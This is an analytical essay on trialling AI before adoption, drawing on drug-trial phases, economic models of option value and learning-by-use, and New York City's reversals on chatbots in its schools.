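People who want AI tested on a few users before many usually point to clinical trials of new drugs. *Step 3*, by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), divides these trials into phases that include more people as evidence accumulates. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) proposes an equivalent of each phase for AI in hospitals.

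In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, for several months to learn how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. For AI, Park and colleagues suggest adjusting the system to its setting and watching people use it on made-up cases, to see whether they misread it or trust it too much. A hospital could do this with actors as patients, before any real consultation is recorded.

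In phase 2, up to several hundred people with the disease take the drug for several months to two years. The researchers look for side effects and early signs that the drug works, but the trial has too few patients to show a benefit. At this stage, an AI system's intended users try it in a real clinic. The 31-physician scribe pilot described earlier was about this size.

Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and tests whether the treatment helps. It also provides most of the safety data, because small studies miss rare side effects. A side effect that affects one person in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 people, but a 95% chance among 3,000. For AI, Park and colleagues want a large study comparing clinicians with and without the tool. Comparing the tool with clinicians would be relevant only if the hospital planned to replace them with it.

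Phase 4 follows several thousand patients after approval. The AI equivalent is to keep measuring whether the system still performs as it did.

Drug trials are valuable by Howard's standard because their results often change the decision. About 70% of drugs get from phase 1 to phase 2, 33% of those reach phase 3, and 25–30% of those move on, so only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three. If an organization pilots 20 AI tools and all 20 pass, it may have chosen the tools well, but it should also check whether any of them could have failed.

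Drug trials also have some of the features that make an AI trial supervised. Before a trial starts, researchers write a protocol that sets who may take part, how many people they will enrol, how long the trial will last, and how they will analyse the data. The FDA, which is independent of the drug's maker, has 30 days to review the plan and can stop the trial with a "clinical hold" if participants face unreasonable risk, though it seldom does.

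Few medical AI products have been through this kind of trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 had a registered prospective trial, and only 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. In Britain, *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) found that the gap most often marked as essential was evidence of effectiveness, which phase 3 trials are designed to provide. The gap arose because studies were too short or lacked a comparison with ordinary care.

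### Where the comparison breaks down

The only way to learn what a drug does to patients is to give it to them, but a hospital can run an AI system on real cases and ignore the output. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* lists this "silent trial" as a stage between tests on old records and a pilot. An AI scribe could draft notes for a month while doctors kept typing their own, and reviewers could then compare the two. If patients agreed to be recorded, this would give a decent estimate of the error rate at almost no risk. It would not show whether doctors catch the errors, because no doctor would be relying on the drafts.

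A more serious difference is that AI systems change after approval. A drug's active ingredient is the same molecule five years later, whereas a scribe may change without the hospital knowing. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that a randomized trial usually takes a year or more, by which time the version it tested may be out of date. They are writing about systems that predict illness, which can become less accurate after retraining because they helped patients. If a sepsis alarm prompts doctors to treat patients early, more of them survive, and a model retrained on the new records may then wrongly learn that such patients were never in much danger.

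Freezing the model would solve only part of this problem. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) argue that a trial tests the users as well as the software, and that users change even when the software does not. A doctor who reads every draft closely in the first month may skim them by the sixth.

In the hospital example, a tool that passes the trial has about a 9% probability of being harmful, which is below the 20% threshold for adoption. But if later updates would make more than about one in eight of the sound tools harmful without anybody noticing, a pass would no longer justify adoption, because the trial tested only the earlier version.

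Rosenthal and colleagues would replace the single trial with continuous measurement, making each hospital's use a small trial of its own and correcting the system as results come in. They borrow from adaptive drug trials, which for more than 30 years have used earlier results to adjust the treatment of later patients. They accept that continued learning may be too risky for surgical robots or systems with no human in the loop. For a scribe, a simpler remedy would be to require notice of every update by contract and then repeat the silent trial. Regulators have not settled how to handle changing models either. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how device makers could detect and respond to changes in models they buy from other companies, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

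The same discussion paper considers a different comparison, with the training of doctors. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a system would pass something like an examination, then work under supervision and be reassessed at intervals. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which Lenz says it has been reluctant to do in practice. Reassessment suits a product that keeps changing better than a single approval does. The weakness of the comparison is that a doctor who passes a hard examination can usually be trusted with easier work that the examination didn't cover, whereas AI systems sometimes fail at tasks that look easier than ones they have just done well.

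AI trials also differ from drug trials in who consents. People in drug trials are volunteers, and the side effects mostly affect only them. In a scribe trial, the doctor volunteers and the hospital can ask the patient for consent. But the patient may talk about a daughter's drinking, and neither the daughter nor a pharmacist who fills a wrong prescription has agreed to take part. If a school lets one class use a chatbot, pupils in the next class compete for marks against work that the chatbot may have written. A right to withdraw protects only people who know they are taking part. In a trial of a frontier model, a user could use the model to attack anyone, including people who don't know about the trial.

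Everyday activities impose risks on bystanders, so their lack of consent does not rule out every trial. But harm to them has to be counted when weighing a trial's value against its harms. Their lack of consent also favours designs that keep errors inside the trial group, for example by having a second person check each drafted note before it leaves the clinic.

### Trials that become permanent

One objection to trials is that nobody ends them, so they only delay adoption. Six months into a trial of an AI tool that writes medical notes, for example, the doctors may like the tool and the secretaries who used to type the notes may have moved to other jobs, which makes the trial easier to extend than to end.

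The objection is more serious than it first appears. In the hospital example, 31 of every 100 tools fail the trial, and 24 of those 31 are harmful. Keeping all 31 would reduce the average value per tool by 89, from a gain of 39 to a loss of 50, the same as adopting every tool without a trial. If the hospital would keep a failed tool more than about 44% of the time, it should have banned the tool at the start.

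NICE's scheme for early use has several safeguards against inertia. The committee lists the important uncertainties, which data should normally be able to resolve within three years. The NHS should use the technology during that period only if the evidence is being generated, and NICE then decides whether to recommend it for routine use. In *NICE's early value assessment* (2025), Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, who assess technologies for NICE, are not sure that these safeguards are enough. Companies must report every year and NICE can withdraw its guidance, but there are no agreed standards for the data and no clear penalty for collecting it badly, beyond a higher chance of rejection later. Non-compliance was widespread in earlier agreements of this kind for drugs. Hospitals are also unlikely to recover what they spent on training and new software if the technology is withdrawn, and removing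 it may add further costs.

The best reply is a stopping rule, fixed in advance, that ends the trial if nobody acts. Under such a rule, the scribe's licences expire on a set date unless a named committee votes to renew them, and the committee may do so only if the results meet a threshold it wrote down before the trial. The hospital should also keep its old way of writing notes in use during the trial, although this costs money and a busy manager will want to cut it first.

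Rules written in advance can cover only the failures that somebody imagined. Nobody would have written a rule for an AI scribe that records treatments the doctor had retracted. So somebody also needs the authority to stop the trial for a reason the rules don't cover, as the FDA can with a drug trial.

### Organizers who want success

The other objection is that the people who run a trial usually hope it will succeed. The vendor wants a sale, and the manager who proposed the pilot wants to be proved right. They can get a favourable result without lying, by recruiting the keenest doctors, starting in the clinic with the simplest cases, or asking whether staff enjoyed the tool instead of counting its errors. They can also decide what counts as an error after seeing the notes, a choice that heavily affected the failure rate in Fox and colleagues' scribe notes.

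Each of these choices lowers the share of harmful tools that the trial catches. If that share falls from 80% to 40% and the hospital knows this, it ignores passing results and loses only the cost of the trial. If the hospital still believes the trial catches 80%, it adopts every tool that passes and loses an average of 9 per tool, plus the cost of the trial, so a biased trial that people trust is worse than a ban.

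Fixing a trial's rules beforehand prevents its organizers from choosing the standard or the finishing date after seeing the results. If there is no real effect, an organizer who checks the results five times at the usual 5% significance threshold, and stops at the first significant result, still has about a 14% chance of finding one. Trials with planned interim checks set stricter thresholds to allow for this.

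Independent evaluators deal with more of the problem. Although they all worked for IBM, Park and colleagues recommend that developers ideally not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases, and suggest using teams with no responsibility for building or selling them. NICE sends its early assessments to outside groups such as Lovell's at the University of Exeter, though the companies remain responsible for collecting and analysing the new data. A hospital with a small budget could ask doctors from another department to mark a mix of notes drafted by the scribe and notes typed by hand, without knowing which were which. This would also show how many errors the typed notes contain.

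Outside evaluators vary in how independent they are. One who needs the vendor's permission to test its next product has a reason to be lenient with this one. It helps if the hospital pays for the evaluation and publishes the stopping rule before the first patient is recorded, so that its staff can see if the tool is still running after it has failed.

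## What the models say about when to ban, trial or adopt

A hospital can lift a ban on an AI tool later, but it may not be able to stop using a tool it has adopted. Economists worked out how to value this difference in the 1970s, and since 2023 several have applied the method to AI. Their advice ranges from decades of delay to immediate full adoption, mostly because they make different assumptions about where evidence of harm comes from.

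### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry studied irreversible projects, such as building on wild land. They showed that if better information is coming, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

Suppose an AI tool brings a hospital a benefit of 1 for each year of full use. If the tool is harmful, it also does 5 in damage each year, a net loss of 4. The proportions are the same as in the earlier hospital example, so a year's use is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 20%. The hospital looks two years ahead, values the second year at 0.9 of the first, and puts the probability of harm at 15%. A year of use is then worth $1 - 0.15 \times 5 = 0.25$, and adopting for both years is worth 0.475. Waiting a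 year and learning nothing would leave only the second year, worth 0.225, so the hospital should apparently adopt at once.

Now suppose research elsewhere will show within the year whether the tool is sound. A hospital that waits will adopt the tool only if it is sound, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.85 = 0.765$. A hospital that adopts immediately and cannot reverse the decision still expects 0.475, because it cannot act on the findings. The hospital should therefore wait, even though the tool is probably sound and each year of use has a positive expected value.

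Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define option value as what a decision-maker who has not yet committed gains from the chance to learn. Here that gain is 0.54, the difference between the value of waiting with the research and waiting without it. The value of information is smaller, at 0.29, because without research the hospital would adopt at once and get 0.475.

Fisher and Hanemann's example concerns a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, which breeders hoped to use to produce corn that grows back every year. They imagine deciding whether to develop the land before anyone knew if the plant would be useful. In their partly hypothetical figures, developing the land has expected future benefits of $3.1 billion, compared with $0.8 billion for preserving it. A planner who ignored the chance to learn more about the plant would therefore develop the land for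 any immediate gain. But the option value is still $0.328 billion, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that.

The OECD calls option value "quasi-option value" and lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the hospital could drop the tool at any time, it would do best to use it this year and act on the research next year, for a total of 1.015. If no research is coming, the hospital only loses a year of use by waiting. A moratorium during which nobody studies the system therefore has no option value, however uncertain the risks are.

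The original proofs cover all-or-nothing decisions and benefits proportional to the size of the project. Later economists found exceptions outside those cases, but Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the real exceptions are unusual and probably unimportant in practice.

Fisher and Hanemann also make an assumption that matters more for AI, which is that what people learn does not depend on how much land they develop. This is reasonable for a wild plant, since botanists learn about it by studying it and not by developing its habitat, but it is much less obvious for a chatbot.

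### If evidence comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, keep the assumption. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

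At the start, nobody knows whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. In their numerical example, they set the initial probability at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to count lesser misuses. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. The probability of an eventual disaster then falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40.

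Sectors should switch to the new technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman let the damage range from one to five times a sector's output and assume that half the sectors using the technology could not stop using it. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8% a year.

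With these numbers, their formula produces a moratorium on the new technology in every sector, lasting about 18 years in the slower-growth case and 9 in the faster one, followed by gradual adoption. The moratorium is this long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old, so society loses little by waiting. If it were just over 25% better at the start, the safest sectors would begin using it immediately.

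A more promising technology should take longer to spread in sectors where the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits. One reason is that a faster-growing technology is more capable, and so more damaging, by the time a disaster strikes. The other is that most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years gives up relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

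Unregulated firms adopt AI too early because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose either taxing its use or barring the most dangerous sectors from using it until a set date, while leaving other sectors unrestricted. They call the second policy a regulatory sandbox, but it involves no supervision and is a moratorium on the riskiest uses.

In this model, society would discover the danger on the same date even if no firm used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave experimentation for future work. The defence is fairly good for some dangers, such as a model helping to write malicious software, which researchers can test in a laboratory. It would be harder to test there whether five years of chatbot use makes pupils worse at algebra.

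### If evidence comes from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption, that harm comes to light only if people use the system. If the system is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the scale of use, so use at half scale gives a 50% chance of discovery. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published by *Economic Policy*, this turns the precautionary argument "on its head".

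To illustrate, let $m$ be the hospital's prior probability that the tool is harmful and $x$ the share of full use in the first year. The benefit is still 1, the damage 5 and the weight on the second year 0.9.

Take first a tool that the hospital can drop at any time. Full adoption is worth $1 - 5m$ in the first year and reveals for certain whether the tool is harmful. In the second year the hospital keeps a sound tool, with probability $1 - m$, and drops a harmful one. The total is

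$$(1 - 5m) + 0.9(1 - m) = 1.9 - 5.9m,$$

which is positive if $m$ is below about 0.32. A hospital that puts the probability of harm at 30% should therefore adopt the tool everywhere. It expects to lose 0.5 in the first year and to gain 0.63 in the second from what it has learned.

A more cautious hospital might try the tool at partial scale, and adopt it fully in the second year if no harm appears. The probability that the tool is harmful and nobody notices is $m(1-x)$, so this plan is worth

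$$x(1 - 5m) + 0.9\left[(1 - m) - 4m(1 - x)\right].$$

Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 adds $1 - 1.4m$, at a constant rate. This is positive at any prior for which adoption could make sense, so if some use is worthwhile, full-scale use is best. At a prior of 30%, full adoption gains 0.13, while a half-scale trial loses 0.16. A trial at 10% of full scale loses 0.05, because a clean result would lower the probability of harm only to 28%, and the hospital would still ban the tool. A partial trial is therefore never best when the tool is reversible, and the hospital should adopt the tool fully at priors below 32% and ban it at higher ones.

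If the hospital cannot reduce its use after finding harm, it loses a further $4x$ in the second year. This happens with probability $mx$, so the plan is now worth

$$x(1 - 5m) + 0.9\left[(1 - m) - 4m(1 - x)\right] - 3.6mx^2.$$

The new term contains $x^2$ because wider use raises both the chance of discovering harm and the amount of harm the hospital is then stuck with. The best scale is where a little more use adds nothing:

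$$x = \frac{1 - 1.4m}{7.2m}.$$

This gives full adoption if $m$ is below about 0.12, and half scale at $m = 0.2$. At half scale the hospital expects to break even in the first year. It has a 10% chance of discovering harm and bearing a second-year loss of 2. Otherwise it adopts fully, which adds 0.8 to the second year's expected value from sound tools and subtracts 0.4 for undetected harmful ones. The second year is therefore worth 0.2, or 0.18 after discounting, while banning the tool and adopting it fully from the start each have an expected value of zero.

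Putting the best scale back into the plan's value gives

$$0.9(1 - 5m) + \frac{(1 - 1.4m)^2}{14.4m},$$

which reaches zero at about $m = 0.23$. Above that the hospital should ban the tool. Even at this limit the best scale is still about 41%, so Gans's assumptions never favour a small trial, whether or not the hospital can go back.

The January 2024 conference version of Gans's paper contains some formulas that do not follow from these payoffs. In the reversible case, a minus sign that should be a plus raises the limit for full adoption from 0.32 to 0.46. A hospital that used this limit and fully adopted at a prior of 40% would expect to lose 0.46. In the irreversible case, the printed best scale at $m = 0.2$ is 57% instead of 50%, and the printed limit for partial adoption is 0.27. A clean first year would justify full use at priors up to 0.27, but the whole plan has an expected loss even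 at some lower priors, for example 0.11 at a prior of 25%. The abstract of the published version, Gans (2025), contains only the general claims that learning by use favours faster adoption, and more so when adoption is reversible. Both claims still hold with the corrected formulas.

The payoffs also show the value of being able to drop a tool after adopting it. At a prior of 25%, a tool that the hospital can drop is worth 0.425, whereas an irreversible one is worth nothing because the hospital should ban it. In this example, the hospital could give up any amount less than 0.425 to keep that option, by retaining its old software or its typists, and still do better than with a ban.

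Full adoption looks attractive in Gans's model partly because one period of full use exposes every harmful tool and the damage stops when use stops. If a year of full use exposed only half of the harmful tools, the limit for adopting a reversible tool would fall from 0.32 to 0.25. A school might well face this problem, since it could use a chatbot for a year and still not know what pupils had failed to learn.

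Gans accepts that some evidence comes from what he calls lab learning. This works well for drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they did in the test, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. In his example, a laboratory could miss that generative AI in a school makes pupils harder to assess and so demotivates them, and that in time it also gives them new and personal ways to learn.

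### Why a small trial can still be best

In his commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) calls for more small-scale experiments to identify harms while people can still limit the damage. This is good advice if a small share of use reveals a larger share of the harm.

Suppose that use at 10% of full scale exposes a harmful tool 80% of the time, and that the hospital can drop the tool afterwards. With a prior of 40%, the trial loses 0.1 in the first year. In the second year the hospital adopts the tool if no harm has appeared, which contributes 0.6 from sound tools and costs $0.08 \times 4 = 0.32$ from harmful ones that escaped notice. The total is

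$$-0.1 + 0.9(0.6 - 0.32) \approx 0.15.$$

A ban is worth 0 and full adoption −0.46, so the trial is the best of the three. It would stop being worthwhile if it exposed fewer than about 69% of harmful tools. Irreversibility reduces its value surprisingly little. If the hospital could never withdraw the tool from that first 10% of users, the trial would still be worth about 0.04.

How much a small trial can reveal depends largely on how common the harm is. Suppose the hospital writes 10,000 notes a year and tries an AI scribe on 1,000 of them, with reviewers who catch every serious fault. A fault that occurs once in 600 notes has an 81% chance of appearing in the trial. One that occurs once in 10,000 notes has a 10% chance of appearing in the trial and 63% in a full year of use. For the rarer fault, evidence grows nearly in proportion to use, as Gans assumes, and the small trial is almost useless.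 Some harms also appear only when nearly everyone uses a system. For example, a school that tries a chatbot in one class will not learn what happens to its examinations when every class has one.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that the chance of a test producing information rises quickly with the first users and more slowly after that. In their model, when the expected harm is too high for immediate release, the best first step is always a test on a limited group, as long as the release is reversible. They leave out fixed costs, such as hiring reviewers, and note that including them would mean some systems merit neither a test nor a release.

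Their result also assumes that everyone can tell whether a test was informative. In Gans's model, a trial that finds no harm may mean that the tool is safe or that the trial was too small to expose the harm. If a 10% trial had only a 32% chance of giving an answer, but the answer was always clear, the trial would still be worth about 0.07 to the hospital at a prior of 40%. The hospital would adopt the tool if the trial showed it was safe and ban it otherwise. This is a reason to check a scribe's notes against recordings instead of waiting for complaints, because the check can show that the scribe works well.

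For the hospital with a benefit of 1 and damage of 5, the different assumptions lead to different first-year decisions at the same prior probability of harm:

| Source of evidence | Can the hospital go back? | Adopt fully | Use at partial scale | Ban for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research that settles the question in a year | Yes | below 0.20 | never | above 0.20 |
| Research that settles the question in a year | No | below 0.12 | never | above 0.12 |
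| Use, in proportion to its scale | Yes | below 0.32 | never | above 0.32 |
| Use, in proportion to its scale | No | below 0.12 | 0.12 to 0.23 | above 0.23 |
| Use, with 80% of harmful tools exposed at 10% scale | Yes | below 0.24 | 0.24 to 0.47 | above 0.47 |

Managers who all put the probability of harm at 25% could therefore defend a ban, a small trial or full adoption. Discussing how they would find out about harm, and whether they could then stop using the system, would help them decide more than arguing over whether the probability is 25% or 20%.

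Guerreiro and colleagues also ask how a regulator could get developers to make the right choice. A tax on harm works if the regulator and developer agree about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax and releases too much. The regulator cannot adjust the tax for this optimism, because it does not know what the developer believes and the developer would gain by pretending to be worried. They therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either permits release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After a test, it decides whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it.

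### A limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator may also know much less than the developer about what the tests have shown. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for a rule that works even if the regulator has no idea what the developer will learn, or how quickly. They judge each rule by how well it does when the developer's evidence arrives in the way that is worst for the regulator, and choose the rule that does best on this test (maximin).

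Koh and Sanguanmoo arrive at a rule that combines a fixed fee with a hard cap on experimentation. The developer pays nothing extra for experimenting more until it reaches the cap, when it must stop. They compare this to a regulatory sandbox.

The freedom below the cap is useful because the developer is assumed to be less cautious than the regulator. If its private evidence is bad enough to make it stop, the regulator would have wanted to stop too. The cap is for cases of "weak optimism", where the evidence is good enough for the developer to continue but not good enough for the regulator. Suppose a developer will continue as long as it puts the probability of harm below 30%, while the regulator would want to stop above 20%. Each month without a disaster lowers the developer's estimate, from 29% to 28% and then to 27%. The developer continues throughout, although a regulator with the same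 evidence would have stopped it at the start.

Without a cap, the regulator's losses from such a process can be arbitrarily large. Weak optimism is also a realistic danger where harms are rare and extreme, because a long quiet period is then to be expected whether or not the system is safe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. In a November 2025 revision of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that "a little learning is dangerous" and can, without strict regulation, lead to worse outcomes than no learning.

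The result depends on the assumptions that nobody can undo the development of the technology, that the developer knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the developer wants at least as much development as the regulator does, whatever the evidence. The regulator must also care about the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that focusing on the worst case is not always, "or even often", a good guide to policy, though they think it is for risky technologies. The assumptions fit a company that publishes a model's weights better than a hospital that uses an AI scribe, because the hospital can switch the scribe off.

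In the first version of the paper, the regulator's beliefs and the cap in the main result both stay fixed. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), both the developer and the regulator can learn from greater use and from the passage of time. Use and time can interact, for example when a side effect appears only after many people have used a system for several years. The best rule is then an "adaptive speed limit", which caps how far the technology may grow in each period. The regulator sets this limit by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence.

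For the irreversible tool with a prior of 20%, this would mean capping use at something like half scale in the first year. If no harm appeared, the cap would rise to full scale, and otherwise it would stay at half. This example matches Koh and Sanguanmoo's model only loosely, because in their model evidence can also arrive while use is expanding. They prove that the regulator does at least as well when a developer grows more slowly than the cap allows, because the developer is less cautious and better informed than the regulator and has still chosen to hold back.

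The regulator should therefore change the cap only on the basis of its own evidence. A vendor's assurance that its scribe is now accurate would not justify expanding a trial from 31 doctors to 100, but the hospital's own review of the notes might. The regulator needs people who can gather and judge such evidence, or it will never have a good reason to change the cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among rules with this worst-case guarantee, only the speed limit gives the regulator no reason to abandon it partway. Under other rules, a developer might stall or press ahead to influence what the regulator does next. The proof assumes a finite number of possible technology levels. Like the earlier result, it also assumes that growth is irreversible and that the developer is better informed and less cautious than the regulator. The model can also allow for safeguards that improve with time,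 as long as harm at larger scale is no easier to prevent. The waiting periods that some people propose between frontier models would be a simple speed limit.

The theorems don't specify how high the cap should be. To set it, the regulator still needs a prior, an estimate of the damage and some idea of how quickly evidence will arrive. A cautious regulator with little evidence could set the first cap at zero, which would be a ban until the regulator had reason to raise the cap.

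### Waiting for someone else's trial

A hospital that runs a trial learns by use, and if it publishes the result, other hospitals can learn by waiting. In the example with a prior of 40%, a hospital that runs its own trial expects to gain 0.15. A hospital that bans the tool until another hospital's trial is finished, then follows the result, expects to gain 0.25 because it avoids the first-year loss of 0.1. If nobody runs a trial, every hospital bans the tool and gains nothing.

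If a second trial would only repeat the first, each hospital wants exactly one trial, run by another hospital. If they cannot coordinate, each may in effect volunteer at random, just often enough that the others are indifferent between volunteering and waiting. The chance that nobody runs the trial is then 16% with two hospitals and 36% with ten, even though the evidence would benefit five times as many hospitals.

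Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed this kind of game in 1999, for players who can see one another's results. Each player experiments too little, because the others learn from its results but don't share its losses. A weaker effect works in the other direction, since a player may experiment now in the hope that good results will encourage others to experiment later. This second effect disappears in the version that Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps published in 2005, where one success proves that the risky option is good. The players stop experimenting at the same level of pessimism as a single player would, although the evidence is worth more to the group.

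The hospitals can make the same mistake. At a prior of 50%, a hospital that runs the trial expects to lose 0.06, so a hospital on its own should ban the tool. But each hospital that watches the trial gains 0.09, so with ten hospitals, one trial is worth 0.75 to the group. Even so, each hospital does better by banning the tool when the others do, and if they all ban it, none of them learns anything about it.

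Free-riding matters less if trials differ enough to make independent mistakes. At a prior of 40%, two hospitals running such trials would together expose 96% of harmful tools. Each would gain 0.38, compared with 0.25 from watching, so both should take part.

Hospitals can also remove the incentive to wait by sharing the cost of a trial. In the example with a prior of 40%, a payment of 0.1 would make the hospital that runs the trial as well off as those that watch it. Ten hospitals splitting the payment would each contribute 0.01 for evidence worth 0.25. The hospital running the trial would have to publish even embarrassing results, since the others would be paying to learn the results whether good or bad.

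A regulator that bans the tool everywhere cannot rely on one of its hospitals to volunteer to test it. If the regulator reasons like a single cautious hospital, it will prohibit trials that would have been worth running for the hospitals as a group. It could instead exempt one hospital from the ban and pay for a trial there. Evidence from other countries may make that trial unnecessary, but their regulators may be waiting for evidence too.

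## School bans that were reversed and then partly restored

New York City's public schools have tried most of the options in the models. They blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, welcomed it that May, and issued fairly permissive guidance in March 2026. Six months later they announced a moratorium for younger pupils and a capped trial for some older ones. Los Angeles and several Australian states also blocked ChatGPT early on and later allowed it, while South Australia tested its own chatbot.

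### New York's first block

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT about five weeks after its release, before anyone could have measured its effects on learning in a classroom. A spokesperson cited "negative impacts on student learning" and concerns about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's answers, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*.

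From the start, the block covered only the department's own devices and networks, and a school could ask for access if it planned to study the technology.

David Banks, the schools chancellor, reversed the ban on May 18, 2023. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* (2023), he wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked how AI could support pupils and teachers, and that pupils would need to understand it in their working lives. The department had consulted technology companies and its own teachers. He still thought that "initial caution was justified".

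The evidence for the reversal was thin. Banks described a middle school in Queens where pupils asked ChatGPT questions and then researched whether the answers were accurate. Its teachers were also trying AI for planning lessons and grading papers. The city's 2026 guidance forbids using AI for grading. A few keen teachers could show that a good lesson with ChatGPT was possible, but not what would happen in the rest of the city's 1,600 schools.

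It was also unclear what the reversal had changed. Klein (2023) asked the department whether it would keep restricting ChatGPT in some form, but had no reply when *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* was published. That October the city announced an AI Policy Lab, which about 15 other districts were likely to join. According to Klein's *180 Degree Turn* (2023), the lab would consider the conditions under which AI could be safe and effective in schools. New York had therefore welcomed AI before working out the conditions for its use. Its first citywide guidance took almost three years to appear, and many schools wrote their own rules in the meantime.

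### From guidance to moratorium in six months

New York City Public Schools (2026) released that guidance on March 24, 2026, and invited comments until May 8. It sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green. Staff could not use AI to grade work, counsel pupils, monitor behaviour or write support plans for pupils with disabilities, but they could use it to brainstorm or draft routine messages. Mills Rodrigo (2026) explains in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that almost all use by pupils was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. Hidalgo (2026) complains in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* that the guidance "restricted nothing". This is nearly true for pupils, but the guidance did restrict teachers.

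Parents organized against the draft guidance. In June, 29 members of the City Council asked for an immediate pause, according to Fordham (2026). Kamar Samuels, who had become chancellor at the start of the year, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". In July he asked principals to stop buying educational software until the final guidance was ready (Chalkbeat, *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases*, 2026). The moratorium followed on September 2, eight days before term started.

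*What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* (Vital City, 2026), by a researcher who has studied education technology at Harvard and MIT, notes that no important study appeared between March and September. It concludes that the new policy is "based on politics, not science", but says its own preference for more AI in high schools isn't really based on science either.

In the NYC Mayor's Office's transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had seen no study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. He did not claim to have new evidence of harm. His argument puts the burden of proof on the seller, as the Wingspread statement does. On that view, the lack of evidence already justified restricting AI in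 March, but the March guidance left each teacher to deal with it. Vital City is probably right that politics decided between the two policies, but the earlier one had no better scientific support.

### A moratorium and a trial in one policy

The moratorium lasts for the 2026–27 school year and covers pupils' own use of generative AI, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when most pupils are 13. It affects nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, and there are exceptions for assistive technology and for pupils who are learning English. The city forbids companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, in every grade.

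The city also said it would disable the AI features of 38 products that schools already used, but it did not name them. Chalkbeat obtained the list more than a month later (*NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools*, 2026). It included widely used reading and maths courses and a chatbot that the education department had built. Several companies said their products contained none of the prohibited AI, and a few had switched off the AI features and received permission to continue.

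High schools have more freedom. Pupils on career courses may use AI under a teacher's supervision, and every high school pupil must take two 45-minute lessons about AI each year. Up to 50,000 pupils, about 17% of those in high school, may also take part in one of five pilots, with at most five classes from each school.

New York City Public Schools sets the time limits below. Vital City suggests some of the measures for Quill and Playlab, and the rest are based on what each tool is meant to teach.

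| Pilot | What pupils do | Time per week | What would show whether it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes | Essays written without the tool, compared with similar classes |
| Edia | Practise maths with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes | Similar problems solved without help some weeks later |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise on texts or videos the teacher has chosen | 20–40 minutes | An unaided test on the same material |
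| Playlab | Use and examine AI apps made for an assignment | 45 minutes | Whether pupils notice errors in unfamiliar AI answers, and whether employers value their projects |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Build an AI project for a local problem | One class period | Whether pupils can explain how their project works and where it fails |

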